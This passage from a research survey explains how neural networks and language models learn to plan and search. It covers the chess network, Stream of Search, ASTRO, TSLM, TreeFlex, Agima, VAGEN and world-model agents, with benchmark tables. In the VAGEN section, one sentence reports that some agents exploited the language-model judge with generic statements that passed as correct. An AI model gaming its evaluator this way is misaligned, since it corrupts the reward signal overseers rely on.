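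Unlike DRC, the chess network learned by imitating the results of MCTS, which used the exact rules of chess. It therefore resembles the imitator in Guez and colleagues' thought experiment, and its look-ahead may be a compressed form of a search that people designed. DRC learned only from rewards, so it is better evidence that a network can learn to plan without copying a planner.

A network can also look ahead correctly and still output the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the chess network's intermediate layers into moves to see what it would have played at each stage. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. The network showed much the same signs of look-ahead in these puzzles as in those it solved. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the last layers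 usually replaced it with a quiet move.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they adjusted it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment let it solve 519 that it had missed before, but it failed 129 that it had previously solved. The training method did not cause the errors, because the search that supplies the training targets would have put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. In 97% of the overridden puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The full engine can use those estimates in its tree search, and with enough simulations it recovers the moves that the policy network discards.

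## Can a language model learn to run its own search?

Unlike DRC and the chess network, whose plans researchers had to decode from internal numbers, a language model can write out its plan, including failed attempts. It normally writes from left to right without revising earlier text, so a search has to propose several next steps, judge them and return to an earlier step when an attempt fails. A program outside the model can manage this process, or the model can learn to manage it.

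### Language models inside a fixed search

In Tree of Thoughts (2023), a state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of reasoning, such as one line of a calculation. The language model proposes several next pieces and usually rates them. A fixed rule, either breadth-first or depth-first search, then decides which to continue. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another.

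RAP, short for "reasoning via planning", and Language Agent Tree Search date from the same year, and both use Monte Carlo tree search. In RAP, the language model also serves as the world model, predicting the state each action leads to. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the rewards that guide RAP's search include the probability the model assigns to an action and the model's own check of whether the step is correct.

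The parts of such a system are easy to separate. *LiTS* (Li and Tao, 2026) presents software in which the proposer, world model and reward model plug into either MCTS or breadth-first search. Li and Tao found that when the number of possible actions is unlimited, the main obstacle is a lack of variety in the model's proposals, not the quality of the rewards. A better selection rule helps little if the branches are nearly the same.

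Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that external search requires many model calls and usually doesn't make the model itself better at reasoning. They instead trained a model to carry out the search in the text it generates.

### Training on searches that include mistakes

Most written solutions leave out failed attempts, so a model trained on them rarely sees anyone recover from a mistake. A search trace includes these attempts. The invented trace below is for a puzzle where the player must combine 2, 3 and 9 to make 21, using each number once and no fractions.

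```
Numbers: 2, 3, 9. Target: 21.
Try 9 × 3 = 27. Left: 2, 27.
    27 + 2 = 29. Not 21.
    27 − 2 = 25. Not 21.
    27 × 2 = 54. Not 21. Dead end.
Go back to 2, 3, 9.
Try 9 − 2 = 7. Left: 3, 7.
    7 × 3 = 21. Target reached.
```

The trace contains six imagined steps, while the solution alone has two. A model that writes such a trace has to work out the result of every step, so it acts as its own world model. Its choice of what to try next is the search policy. When the model backtracks, the failed attempt stays in the text for it to read.

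Searchformer (Lehnert et al., 2024) learns from traces of A*. Gandhi and colleagues say it was meant to imitate A* closely and make it more efficient. They trained their own model on a mixture of imperfect searches, hoping it would find new strategies.

"Stream of Search" used Countdown, a game like the one above with four starting numbers. Twelve hand-written strategies, based on breadth-first and depth-first search with two simple heuristics, produced 500,000 traces, of which only about 57% reached the target. The traces included the states, the order of exploration and the backtracks, but not the heuristic values, so the model had to learn on its own which states were promising.

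A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these traces, solved 51.27% of new problems. An identical model trained only on correct solutions to the same 500,000 problems solved 25.73%. Training on failed searches therefore helped more than training on extra correct solutions. The search model did slightly worse than the average of the 12 strategies, but a program did the arithmetic exactly for those strategies, while the model made about two arithmetic errors per trace. The model also didn't copy any one strategy, since the states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first search, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

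Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further in two ways. In one, the model searched for solutions to training problems, learned from 100,000 of its own correct traces, and repeated the cycle. In the other, an actor-critic method rewarded traces for being correct and short. The resulting models solved 36% of the problems that the hand-written searches had left unsolved, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

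Other methods give the model more help. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) edits the model's own search traces by replacing a branch with a step from a known solution, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue searching from there. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) uses training examples that show when and where to backtrack. Each example goes back only one step, but the trained model can repeat this to go back several.

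Imitating a search also has drawbacks. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found in experiments on Countdown and Sudoku that the model can become tied to the search strategy in its training data and can produce needlessly long traces. Reinforcement learning helped the backtracking models find new and more efficient strategies.

### From search traces to reinforcement learning

In January 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* called it an open question in public research whether language models could run complex searches in their own text. Such a search requires a model to abandon a line of reasoning before finishing it and return to any earlier point. In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach both abilities to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using mathematics problems.

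1. Search. MCTS with the PUCT rule builds a tree of solution steps for each problem. At each expansion, a language model writes eight possible next steps and completes the solution 16 times from each. The share of correct answers gives the value of the step.
2. Flattening. A program picks one good solution and up to two branches that ended in different wrong answers. It joins them into a single path that goes back from each wrong answer to an earlier shared step.
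3. Rewriting. The language model turns this path into ordinary prose. At each return, the text expresses doubt in a fixed phrase and then names the step to go back to.
4. Imitation. Llama 3.1 trains on about 36,000 of these solutions.
5. Reinforcement learning. The model writes its own solutions and learns from whether the final answers are correct.

The last stage uses a version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Each correct solution scores 1 and each wrong one −1, and the training signal for a solution is its score minus the average. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is −0.5, so training makes every token in the correct ones more likely, with a signal of 1.5, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a signal of −0.5. Backtracking gets no separate reward. It becomes more common if it appears more often in correct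 solutions, but a pointless detour in a correct solution gets the same credit as a useful one. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the signal is zero, so the researchers kept only problems that the model solved between 1% and 75% of the time.

As a control, they trained another copy of Llama 3.1 on solutions from the same search trees, but without the failed branches or backtracks. The table shows scores on three mathematics tests.

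| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| Direct solutions | 65.8% | 45.2% | 16.7% |
| Search traces | 69.6% | 51.9% | 13.3% or 16.3% (the paper gives both) |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 60.5% | 27.1% |
| Search traces, then reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

The full method raised the MATH-500 score by 16 points, but the control raised it by 14 without any examples of backtracking. On the other two tests, the search traces added 3 to 4 points after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning and good solutions, and a smaller part from learning to search.

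The model backtracked more as reinforcement learning went on, and its solutions grew from under 2,000 tokens to about 6,000. Across checkpoints, the number of backtracks correlated with test scores at 0.82 to 0.85. The correlation doesn't show that backtracking raised the scores, because both increased during training.

It is also hard to tell when reinforcement learning creates backtracking and when it only strengthens it. Kim and colleagues point out that many open projects started from models that already reflected on their answers and backtracked before reinforcement learning began. They chose Llama 3 because it did not, but then taught it to backtrack by imitation, so their experiment doesn't show that backtracking can arise from rewards alone.

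### A separate network that steers the search

*Policy Guided Tree Search for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to steer it. The language model writes the reasoning steps, one sentence each. The network takes the tree built so far as input, including the language model's internal numbers for each step, and chooses one of four actions.

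| Action | What it does | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Adds a next step | Score of the new step − 0.1 |
| Branch | Tries an alternative to the current step | New score − old score − 0.2 |
| Backtrack | Goes back a chosen number of steps and tries an alternative there | New score − scores of the steps it takes back − 0.5 |
| Stop | Ends the search | Quality of the finished solution |

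Replacing a step that scores 0.3 with one that scores 0.7 gives a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2. The score reflects the probability the language model assigns to a step, which is quick to compute but doesn't show whether the step is right. The reward for stopping can use the correct answer because the network needs rewards only during training. The network learned from at most 1,000 examples per task.

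The table compares methods using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Token use is relative to a single chain of reasoning. The figure for the vote assumes that all chains are about the same length.

| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH | Tokens | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
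| Single chain of reasoning | 83.5% | 1 | 34.4% | 1 | 14.7% |
| Majority vote of four chains | 87.8% | About 4 | 42.2% | About 4 | 15.7% |
| MCTS | 86.1% | 13.3 | 43.8% | 16.3 | 34.3% |
| Policy-Guided Tree Search | 85.3% | 1.3 | 41.0% | 5.3 | 18.7% |

On GSM8K, the learned policy came close to MCTS with a tenth of the tokens. On MATH, it used a third as many tokens as MCTS, but a vote among four chains scored higher and used even fewer. MCTS scored far higher on GPQA, which Li attributes to the difficulty and variety of the questions and the small number of training examples.

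The learned policy was also better at ignoring options it didn't need. On a set of algebra problems, raising the limit from two alternatives per step to eight increased MCTS's token use from 399 to 3,282 per problem, while the learned policy's rose from 252 to 371. Both became more accurate, with MCTS reaching 62.6% and the learned policy 61.5%. At the usual limit of four alternatives, accuracy was 60.6% when the trained network chose the search actions and 55.5% when the language model chose them itself, without training.

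### Giving each branch its own text

When a search is written as one long text, every failed branch stays in the model's context as it continues. *TSLM* (Tree-Structured Language Modeling; Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) avoids this by splitting the text wherever the search branches.

1. The model lists several possible next steps one after another, so each can differ from those before it. After each step, it writes a marker for a step worth continuing, a dead end or a solution.
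2. A program copies each step worth continuing into a separate text that contains the path leading to it and none of the other branches' later work.
3. The model continues from each of these texts in turn, until it finds a solution or has nothing left to try.

The model learns what to propose and what to discard, but it explores the rest in an order set by a fixed rule, usually breadth-first search.

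The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on complete search trees, using at most 10,000 examples per task. The tasks included the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. The training grids were no larger than 10 by 10. Tree of Thoughts was credited with solving a problem if any of its first 100 finished attempts was correct, while the other methods had one attempt.

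| Method | Game of 24 | Grids up to 10×10 | Grids up to 20×20 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions only | 17% | 78.2% | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Trained on the search as one text | 47% | 99.7% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | 15% | 24.0% | 6.0% | 60.8% |
| Tree of Thoughts, 100 attempts | 32% | 95.0% | 42.7% | 62.3% |
| TSLM | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 61.6% |

(The paper's conclusion gives different figures for larger grids, 76.5% for TSLM and 26% for Tree of Thoughts.)

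The second row is the most useful comparison, because that model was also trained on failed attempts but kept the whole search in one text. Splitting the search into separate texts more than doubled the success rate in the Game of 24 but gave a smaller advantage on GSM8K. Tree of Thoughts used the model trained only on solutions, so its lower scores reflect both weaker training and a different kind of search.

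TSLM can also detect when a puzzle has no solution, because its search runs out of steps to try. It stopped without an answer on 97 of 100 impossible Game of 24 puzzles, while the models that write a single text almost always gave a false solution. But the method needs training trees with solutions that a program can check, and good trees are hard to make for open-ended work. For GSM8K, the researchers built the trees by combining known solutions with branches sampled by Tree of Thoughts, so part of the training data still came from a fixed search.

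### An agent that navigates its own tree

*TreeFlex* goes further by letting the language model choose which branch to work on next. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) designed it for tasks that take many actions, such as researching a question or fixing a software bug. One model alternates between two roles.

- In the Reflection role, it sees the task and a short summary of every saved state. It picks a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there.
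- In the Execution role, it sees only the path that led to that state and carries out the instruction. It then saves a new state with a summary, or proposes a final solution.

The surrounding software restores each chosen state, including the files in a software project. When Execution proposes a solution, Reflection either approves it or sends the work back to another state. The model can therefore go deeper, start a new branch, return to an abandoned one or stop, without using a formula to rank the states.

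GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains both roles together. A complete search, including all its branches, counts as one attempt and scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. For each choice, the model trains on exactly the text it saw when it made that choice. Small penalties discourage invalid commands and, in research tasks, work outside the instruction, but nothing rewards a particular shape of search tree.

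The researchers compared TreeFlex with two agents that have no search tree. ReAct keeps everything in one growing text. FoldAgent works on subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a report of each. All three could hold about 32,000 tokens at a time, and TreeFlex could choose a state to resume at most ten times. The research test had 150 questions and used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The software test had 500 bugs and used a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. "RL" in the table stands for reinforcement learning.

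| Agent | Research, before RL | Research, after RL | Software, before RL | Software, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 36.2% | 41.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| FoldAgent | 33.1% | 42.8% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| FoldAgent, prompted to split work into small steps | Not tested | Not tested | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| TreeFlex | 43.6% | 48.8% | 51.1% | 54.9% |

On the research questions, TreeFlex scored 7.4 points higher than ReAct before reinforcement learning and 7.3 points higher after it. Training therefore improved both agents by about the same amount, and TreeFlex's advantage came from its tree and prompts, which let a model navigate reasonably well without this training.

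TreeFlex also did much more work. It made about 30 document searches and reads per research question, compared with 5 for ReAct, and spent 29 minutes on each bug, compared with 6 for the standard FoldAgent. But the extra work explains only part of its lead on research questions. Five ReAct attempts, combined by vote, made 27 searches and reads in total and scored 44.0%. A ReAct agent that could hold 254,000 tokens scored 42.7%. TreeFlex also searched more on hard questions, making about 30 document searches compared with 9 on easy ones. Its largest relative gain was on the hard questions, where it scored 13.4% and ReAct scored 3.9%.

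Unlike ASTRO, TreeFlex backtracked less after training on software tasks. The share of attempts in which it returned to an earlier state fell from 43% to 12% while its success rate rose, possibly because better first attempts left less to undo. On research questions, Li and colleagues tried seven versions of the training objective. By the end of training, the share of searches that branched ranged from 44% to 83%, but accuracy ranged only from 44.2% to 48.8%. The amount of backtracking is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent searches. The researchers trained each version only once and did not report a test in which a fixed rule chose among the same saved states, so the value of letting the model choose remains uncertain.

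### What can be proved about learning to search?

ASTRO and Stream of Search both began with imitation. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a transformer can learn to backtrack when it is rewarded only for success.

The agent starts at the top of a hidden tree in which every node has either k children or none. One of the nodes without children, called leaves, is the goal. At each step, the agent sees which node it is at and whether that node is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move down to any child or up to the parent. Repeating a move from the same node ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

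The transformer has two attention heads, components that look up earlier information, in this case from the agent's history. One makes moves the agent has already tried at the current node less likely. The other uses the labels to make the agent go up from a wrong leaf but not from an inner node. Once the agent has tried every child of an inner node, the first head has suppressed all the downward moves, so going up becomes the most likely choice. Together, the two heads carry out a depth-first search that picks untried branches at random.

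The main theorems show that policy gradient can produce this mechanism from weights that start at zero, in two stages. The agent first trains on trees with a single level below the top, where it learns to leave a wrong leaf and avoid repeating moves. At this point, its success rate on a tree of depth l is at most on the order of

1 / k^(l−1)

because it usually fails to go up after exhausting the children of a lower inner node. It has to guess the right branch at every level except the last. With three children per node and a depth of four, the expression equals 1/27, or about 4%.

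The agent then trains on trees of depth two, and training changes only how strongly the first head suppresses moves already tried. After training, the agent can find the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, for any small ε chosen in advance, on every such tree up to a maximum depth L. The training trees stay at depth two even when L is larger, but the bound on the number of updates grows in proportion to k^L, so a guarantee for deeper trees requires longer training.

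Starting with shallow trees lets the agent succeed often enough to learn. An untrained agent picks uniformly at random from k + 1 moves. With k = 3, its chance of going straight to the goal is 1 in 4 on a tree of depth one, but only 1 in 256 at depth four. For a similar reason, ASTRO left out problems that its model almost never solved.

The proof assumes that the goal is equally likely to be under any child, that the representations of different nodes, moves and labels don't overlap, and that k and the number of possible node identities are large. It uses exact gradients, averaged over all possible episodes. In simulations with k = 3 and ordinary sampled gradients, agents trained on trees of depth one and two behaved broadly as the theory predicts on trees up to depth four. When some branches were more likely to contain the goal, discounting later rewards led the agent to try those branches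 first. Yang and colleagues proved that this order gives the shortest average search, but showed only in simulations that training produces it.

Real language models have many layers and start from pretrained weights, so the proof doesn't carry over to them directly. The environment also removes much of the difficulty of search in practice. It supplies a fixed list of moves and labels every wrong leaf, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem has to think of the possible steps and recognise dead ends itself. The learned policy doesn't estimate how promising a state is, and it visits on average half the leaves of a balanced tree before it finds the goal, which would be five billion leaves with ten choices at each of ten steps.

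## Can an agent learn to plan with futures it generates itself?

A language model that writes out a search has to predict the result of every step it tries. In Countdown this takes only arithmetic, but in Sokoban the model has to predict where the objects on the board will be. An agent can make this prediction as a picture or a written description, and can either generate it itself or call a separate world model.

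### Agima: drawing the next board

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) introduces Agima, a single model that reads and generates both text and images. Agima takes a picture of the board, writes an action, draws the board as it would look afterwards, and continues from its own drawing. Real and imagined pictures enter the model in the same way. I2A also imagined Sokoban boards, but it followed a fixed pattern of rollouts, whereas the text Agima writes between pictures determines what it imagines.

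The researchers started from BAGEL, an existing model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate three kinds of trace.

- A linear rollout alternates actions and pictures along a single plan.
- Counterfactual branching follows one plan but tries a different push at up to three critical points. The trace shows the result, rejects it and returns to the plan. A program picks points where the alternative push makes the puzzle unsolvable.
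- Forward thinking imagines two longer plans from the same position, compares how they end and chooses one. In Sokoban, a search program finds the second plan by starting with a different first push.

All three use the same solved puzzles, so any difference between the resulting agents comes from the form of the traces. The pictures in the traces show real boards, and the model learns to reproduce them.

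### How long can imagined pictures replace real ones?

In the main test, which used linear rollouts, the researchers trained Agima on two-box Sokoban and tested it on four-box puzzles, varying how many moves it had to plan and carry out before it saw the real board again. They did the same in Pacman, mazes and PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The results in brackets are for an action-only version, trained from the same base model on the same tasks, which wrote its moves without drawing anything.

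| Moves before the next real picture | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 84% | 62% | 42% |
| 3 | 53% (10%) | 38% (25%) | 59% (54%) | 24% (12%) |
| 5 | 40% (2%) | 37% (1%) | 40% (23%) | 18% (1%) |
| 10 | 15% (0%) | 7% (0%) | 21% (2%) | 9% (1%) |
| No further pictures | 19% (0%) | 6% (0%) | 3% (0%) | 3% (3%) |

When given a real picture every five moves, Agima solved 40% of four-box puzzles, compared with 2% for the action-only version. Imagined futures could therefore replace real feedback for a few moves, but success fell sharply when real pictures came only every ten moves.

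Other action-only models sometimes did better. Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the same mazes, solved 85% with a real picture every three moves. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training on these tasks and are no longer their developers' strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 20% of the Sokoban puzzles at five moves, half of Agima's rate. But it solved 36% of the mazes with no further pictures, compared with Agima's 3%.

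To check that Agima used its drawings, the researchers replaced them during the five-move test.

| Pictures given to Agima | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Blank images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| The last real picture, now outdated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| True results of its actions | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Agima clearly depends on what the images show, but the drop with blank images overstates what imagination adds, because Agima had never trained with blanks. It solved 8% of the mazes with blank images, fewer than the 23% solved by the action-only version, which uses no images and is the fairer comparison.

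True pictures (last row) raised success in Sokoban by only three points, so most failures there came from choosing bad moves. In Pacman, where the model also has to predict a moving ghost, true pictures more than doubled success.

### Comparing imagined plans

The researchers tested the other two kinds of trace on puzzles designed so that hasty choices lead to failure. In the Deadlock set, some legal pushes make the puzzle unsolvable, but this becomes apparent only later. In the Structural Fork set, some choices lead to dead ends. The agents saw only the starting board, and each result comes from 100 puzzles.

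| Training traces | Deadlock, 2 boxes | 3 boxes | 4 boxes | Fork, 2 boxes | 3 boxes | 4 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rollout | 22% | 39% | 27% | 87% | 34% | 22% |
| Branching | 30% | 39% | 32% | 84% | 39% | 32% |
| Forward thinking | 60% | 48% | 24% | 93% | 46% | 22% |

Differences of a few points could be chance, but forward thinking clearly helped on two-box Deadlock puzzles. It didn't help with four boxes, perhaps because prediction errors build up more over two long plans. It also helped in Pacman levels where eating the nearer food first leaves no escape from the ghost. With four pieces of food on an 8 by 8 grid, the success rate rose from 22% to 54%.

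### What reinforcement learning changed

After this training, Agima still compared plans mostly because its examples had done so. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on ordinary three-box puzzles. The agent planned a whole solution from the starting picture, carried it out, and received a reward only if it solved the puzzle. The updates applied only to the text, with the pictures kept as context, so the reward acted on decisions such as whether to try another plan and where to branch. Training the text could still have changed the agent's drawings, and the paper does not report the drawings' overall accuracy.

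The table combines the three- and four-box Deadlock and Structural Fork sets, 400 puzzles in all. Each agent began from a mixture of linear rollouts and its own kind of trace.

| Agent | Solved before | Solved after | Imagined steps before | Imagined steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward thinking | 30.3% | 41.0% | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| Branching | 30.0% | 50.3% | 23.6 | 21.6 |

Both agents solved more puzzles with fewer imagined steps. The action-only version, which learned to pick better moves without imagining them, improved to about 15% on its training puzzles but stayed near zero on these sets.

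The forward-thinking agent also developed a format that its examples had not contained. It imagined one plan, judged the outcome, and imagined another only if it expected the first to fail, sometimes going on to a third. On three-box Deadlock puzzles, the share in which it imagined a second plan fell from 83% before reinforcement learning to 22% afterwards. In the puzzles where it imagined a second plan, it had judged the first a failure 32% of the time before reinforcement learning and 100% of the time afterwards. When the researchers carried out these first plans, 61% of those from before reinforcement learning actually failed, compared with 95.5% of those from afterwards.

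The agent was worse at noticing failures than these figures suggest. After training, it failed on 236 of the 400 puzzles but imagined a second plan on only 123. So on at least 113 puzzles, it went ahead with a single plan that did not work.

The branching agent tried slightly more alternatives, raising its average from 1.70 to 1.89 per puzzle. More of them came at critical decisions, where another available move would have made the puzzle unsolvable. The agent still looked only one move ahead in each branch.

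### Rewarding accurate predictions

Agima learned to make predictions in earlier training, and its reinforcement learning rewarded success but not the accuracy of those predictions. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded both. Its agent, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, sees a picture each turn and responds only in text, with a description of the current state, its reasoning, a prediction of the next state and an action.

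A separate language model acts as judge. It compares the description and the prediction with the true state, such as the positions of the player, boxes and targets. The reward for each turn is

0.5 · (accuracy of description) + 0.5 · (accuracy of prediction) + format reward + task reward

The researchers also changed how training assigns credit to the agent's words. Their method first estimates how good each turn was, then spreads that estimate over the words the agent wrote in that turn. Standard training instead assigns credit word by word, working backwards from the end of the episode.

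The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for Sokoban and for the average of five tasks, including navigation and robot manipulation.

| What the agent writes before acting | Sokoban | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Description of the current state | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Prediction of the next state | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Both, with the accuracy reward and turn-level credit | 0.79 | 0.82 |

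In Sokoban, having agents write a description and a prediction helped little until the researchers changed the training. The accuracy reward alone consistently improved on the basic version, while turn-level credit alone gave large but unstable gains. Agents that wrote their descriptions in ordinary language scored 0.61, compared with 0.28 for those that listed coordinates, probably because the model could not read exact positions from a picture.

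Some agents learned to exploit the judge with generic statements that passed as correct but contained little information about the current state. The reward also requires the true state at every turn, which a simulator can supply but a camera usually can't. And the agent predicts only the result of the action it has chosen, so it can't compare the outcomes of different actions. Prediction here works more as an aid to learning a good policy than as a search.

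### How far ahead should an agent imagine?

The agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* learns how many steps to imagine before it acts. It uses one language model to choose actions and another, the world model, to predict the text the environment would return. The world model has 8 billion parameters in the main experiments. If the agent considers opening a fridge, the world model describes what the agent would see inside. The two models alternate for K steps, and the agent then uses the whole rollout to choose its real action. When K = 0, the agent acts without imagining any steps.

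A small layer added to the agent gives a probability for each value of K, up to 5 in household tasks and 8 in simulated science experiments. After learning from the labelled examples described earlier, the agent trains by an actor-critic method with the reward

r = (environment reward) − 0.2·K − 0.01

for each real action. The training adjusts the choice of K and the choice of action together. The researchers also built a version that needs no training of the agent, in which a prompt asks the model to choose K and to reflect on the rollout before acting.

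The table gives success rates with Qwen3-8B as the agent. ALFWorld has household tasks, ScienceWorld has science experiments (here, ones not seen in training), and WebShop has online shopping tasks.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, untrained | 19.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| RAP (Monte Carlo tree search), untrained | 28.6% | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, untrained | 41.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% |
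| Imitation of experts only | 70.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Imitation plus practice at predicting states | 82.1% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | 88.6% | 57.0% | 68.1% |

On a fourth benchmark, StableToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, the trained agent passed 68% of solvable tasks and the best alternative passed 44%.

Without the reinforcement learning stage, success in ALFWorld fell from 88.6% to 71.4%. The agent completed 100 of 140 tasks, one more than the agent that only imitated experts. Imagined futures therefore barely helped until the agent had practised using them. But reinforcement learning also trained the agent's actions, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing K well.

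Two further comparisons help separate the causes. An agent that used similar computation to choose among several candidate actions, without imagining their results, reached 78.1%. A version of VAGEN reached 78.9%, but this may understate the method's strength because the researchers, whose own method competes with it, adapted it from pictures to text.

Imagining also takes time. The trained agent's median decision took 14.2 seconds, and the median time spent imagining was 7.8 seconds.

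### Learning when to consult a world model

Models without special training can vary widely in how often they call a world model. In Qian and colleagues' interactive tasks, Llama 4 Maverick used the world model in 99.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 21%. Llama's average success fell by eight percentage points, while GPT-5's rose by one. Success was generally lower when models made more calls. Qian and colleagues concluded that agents need training to use a world model, but warned that rewarding calls could teach them to call it indiscriminately.

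*Thinking with Imagination* (2026) avoids this by training in two phases. Its agent, Astra-VL, answers questions about spatial scenes and can call a simulator for an imagined view. The first phase encourages calls, because the model might otherwise learn to give short direct answers before it has learned to use the simulator. In the second phase, the model also answers with calls forbidden, and the reward depends on how much the simulator improved on that answer. This is close to the value of computation, measured by trying both options. The agent in *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) also learned to simulate selectively, doing so in 42.5% of examples. It could reject a misleading rollout and rely on the original image instead.

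In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained an agent to operate a phone. Before tapping the screen, the agent can call a world model that predicts the next screen as web-page code, which a browser turns into a picture. The agent trained entirely inside this world model. Over 15 rounds, its calls to the model fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 per task, while its average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.52.

The reward itself explains part of this fall. It compares the number of calls in each attempt with the average for a group of eight attempts at the same task. If μ is the difference from that average, divided by the average, the call term is

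- 0.5 − 0.5μ for a successful attempt, but at least 0.1
- 0.9μ − 0.1 for a failed attempt, but at most −0.1

Suppose the average is four calls. A success scores 0.75 with two calls and 0.25 with six, while a failure scores −0.55 with two and −0.1 with six. The agent therefore does best by calling often when it is likely to fail and rarely when it is likely to succeed. As successes become more common, the agent has more incentive to call less. The term has one tenth the weight of success, and removing it lowered success on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, from 39.8% to 37.2%. Han and Qian report that the remaining calls came mainly at uncertain moments, but their figures show only the average number of calls.

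An agent without a separate simulator can also learn when to plan. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a language model to decide at each turn whether to make a plan, continue an old one or act directly. A plan lists proposed actions and the states the model predicts will follow. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, data analysis and web research, the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2.0 percentage points, but the average plan became 22.8% longer. Most plans were still short, and only 14.9% of turns had a plan with two or more steps.

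Before reinforcement learning, the full model answered 66.6% of questions correctly. Replacing the predicted states with unstructured text lowered this to 65.2%. Removing the option to skip planning lowered it to the same score and made the model write 11% more. Removing its free-form reasoning lowered the score to 46.8%. In these tasks, the model relied far more on that reasoning than on explicit predictions of what would happen next.

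## When does a learned planner beat a fixed search, and what does it give up?

I2A matched MCTS in Sokoban with about one eighteenth of the imagined steps. But each of its steps took more computation, and its rival had no learned policy, so that ratio doesn't show which planner was better. A fair comparison between a learned planner and a fixed search has to hold four things equal:

- Imagined steps, which matter most when the world model is slow.
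- Total computation, including training and the networks that choose the steps and interpret the results.
- Training data. The fixed search should get a policy and value function trained on data as good as the learned planner's.
- Access to the true rules. An exact simulator gives a planner an advantage over one that has to learn its model.

A learned planner can solve the same share of puzzles as a fixed search in fewer imagined steps, yet use more total computation because it runs large networks at every step.

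| | Learned planner | Fixed search |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined steps per move | 25 | 500 |
| Units of computation per step | 40 | 1 |
| Units of computation per move | 1,000 | 500 |

The learned planner takes a twentieth as many steps as the fixed search but uses twice the computation. With smaller networks that need 10 units per step, it would use 250 units per move, less than the fixed search. But if learning to search took 10 billion more units than training the fixed search's networks, the saving of 250 units per move would make up for the extra training only after 40 million moves.

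Studies often report only some of these quantities. A comparison by frames, for instance, leaves out the 19 steps Thinker imagines per move. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tree search for language models, calls for a standard way of reporting computation so that readers can compare results across studies.

### What does the convergence of UCT guarantee?

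Fixed search has one advantage that no benchmark score captures. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, gave a theorem stating that UCT finds the best action if it runs for long enough. The theorem has several conditions:

- The problem ends within a fixed number of moves, D.
- Each state has a limited number of actions.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The exploration bonus is multiplied by D.
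- The search can sample the result of any action from an accurate simulator.

After n simulations, the error in the expected value at the root is at most on the order of log(n)/n, and the probability of choosing a wrong action falls towards zero as a power of n.

The argument works upwards from the bottom of the tree. UCT's bonus for a neglected action grows without limit, so the search keeps returning to every action. At the lowest level, choosing an action is an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, and the search chooses the best action more and more often. The averages one level up therefore approach that action's value, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

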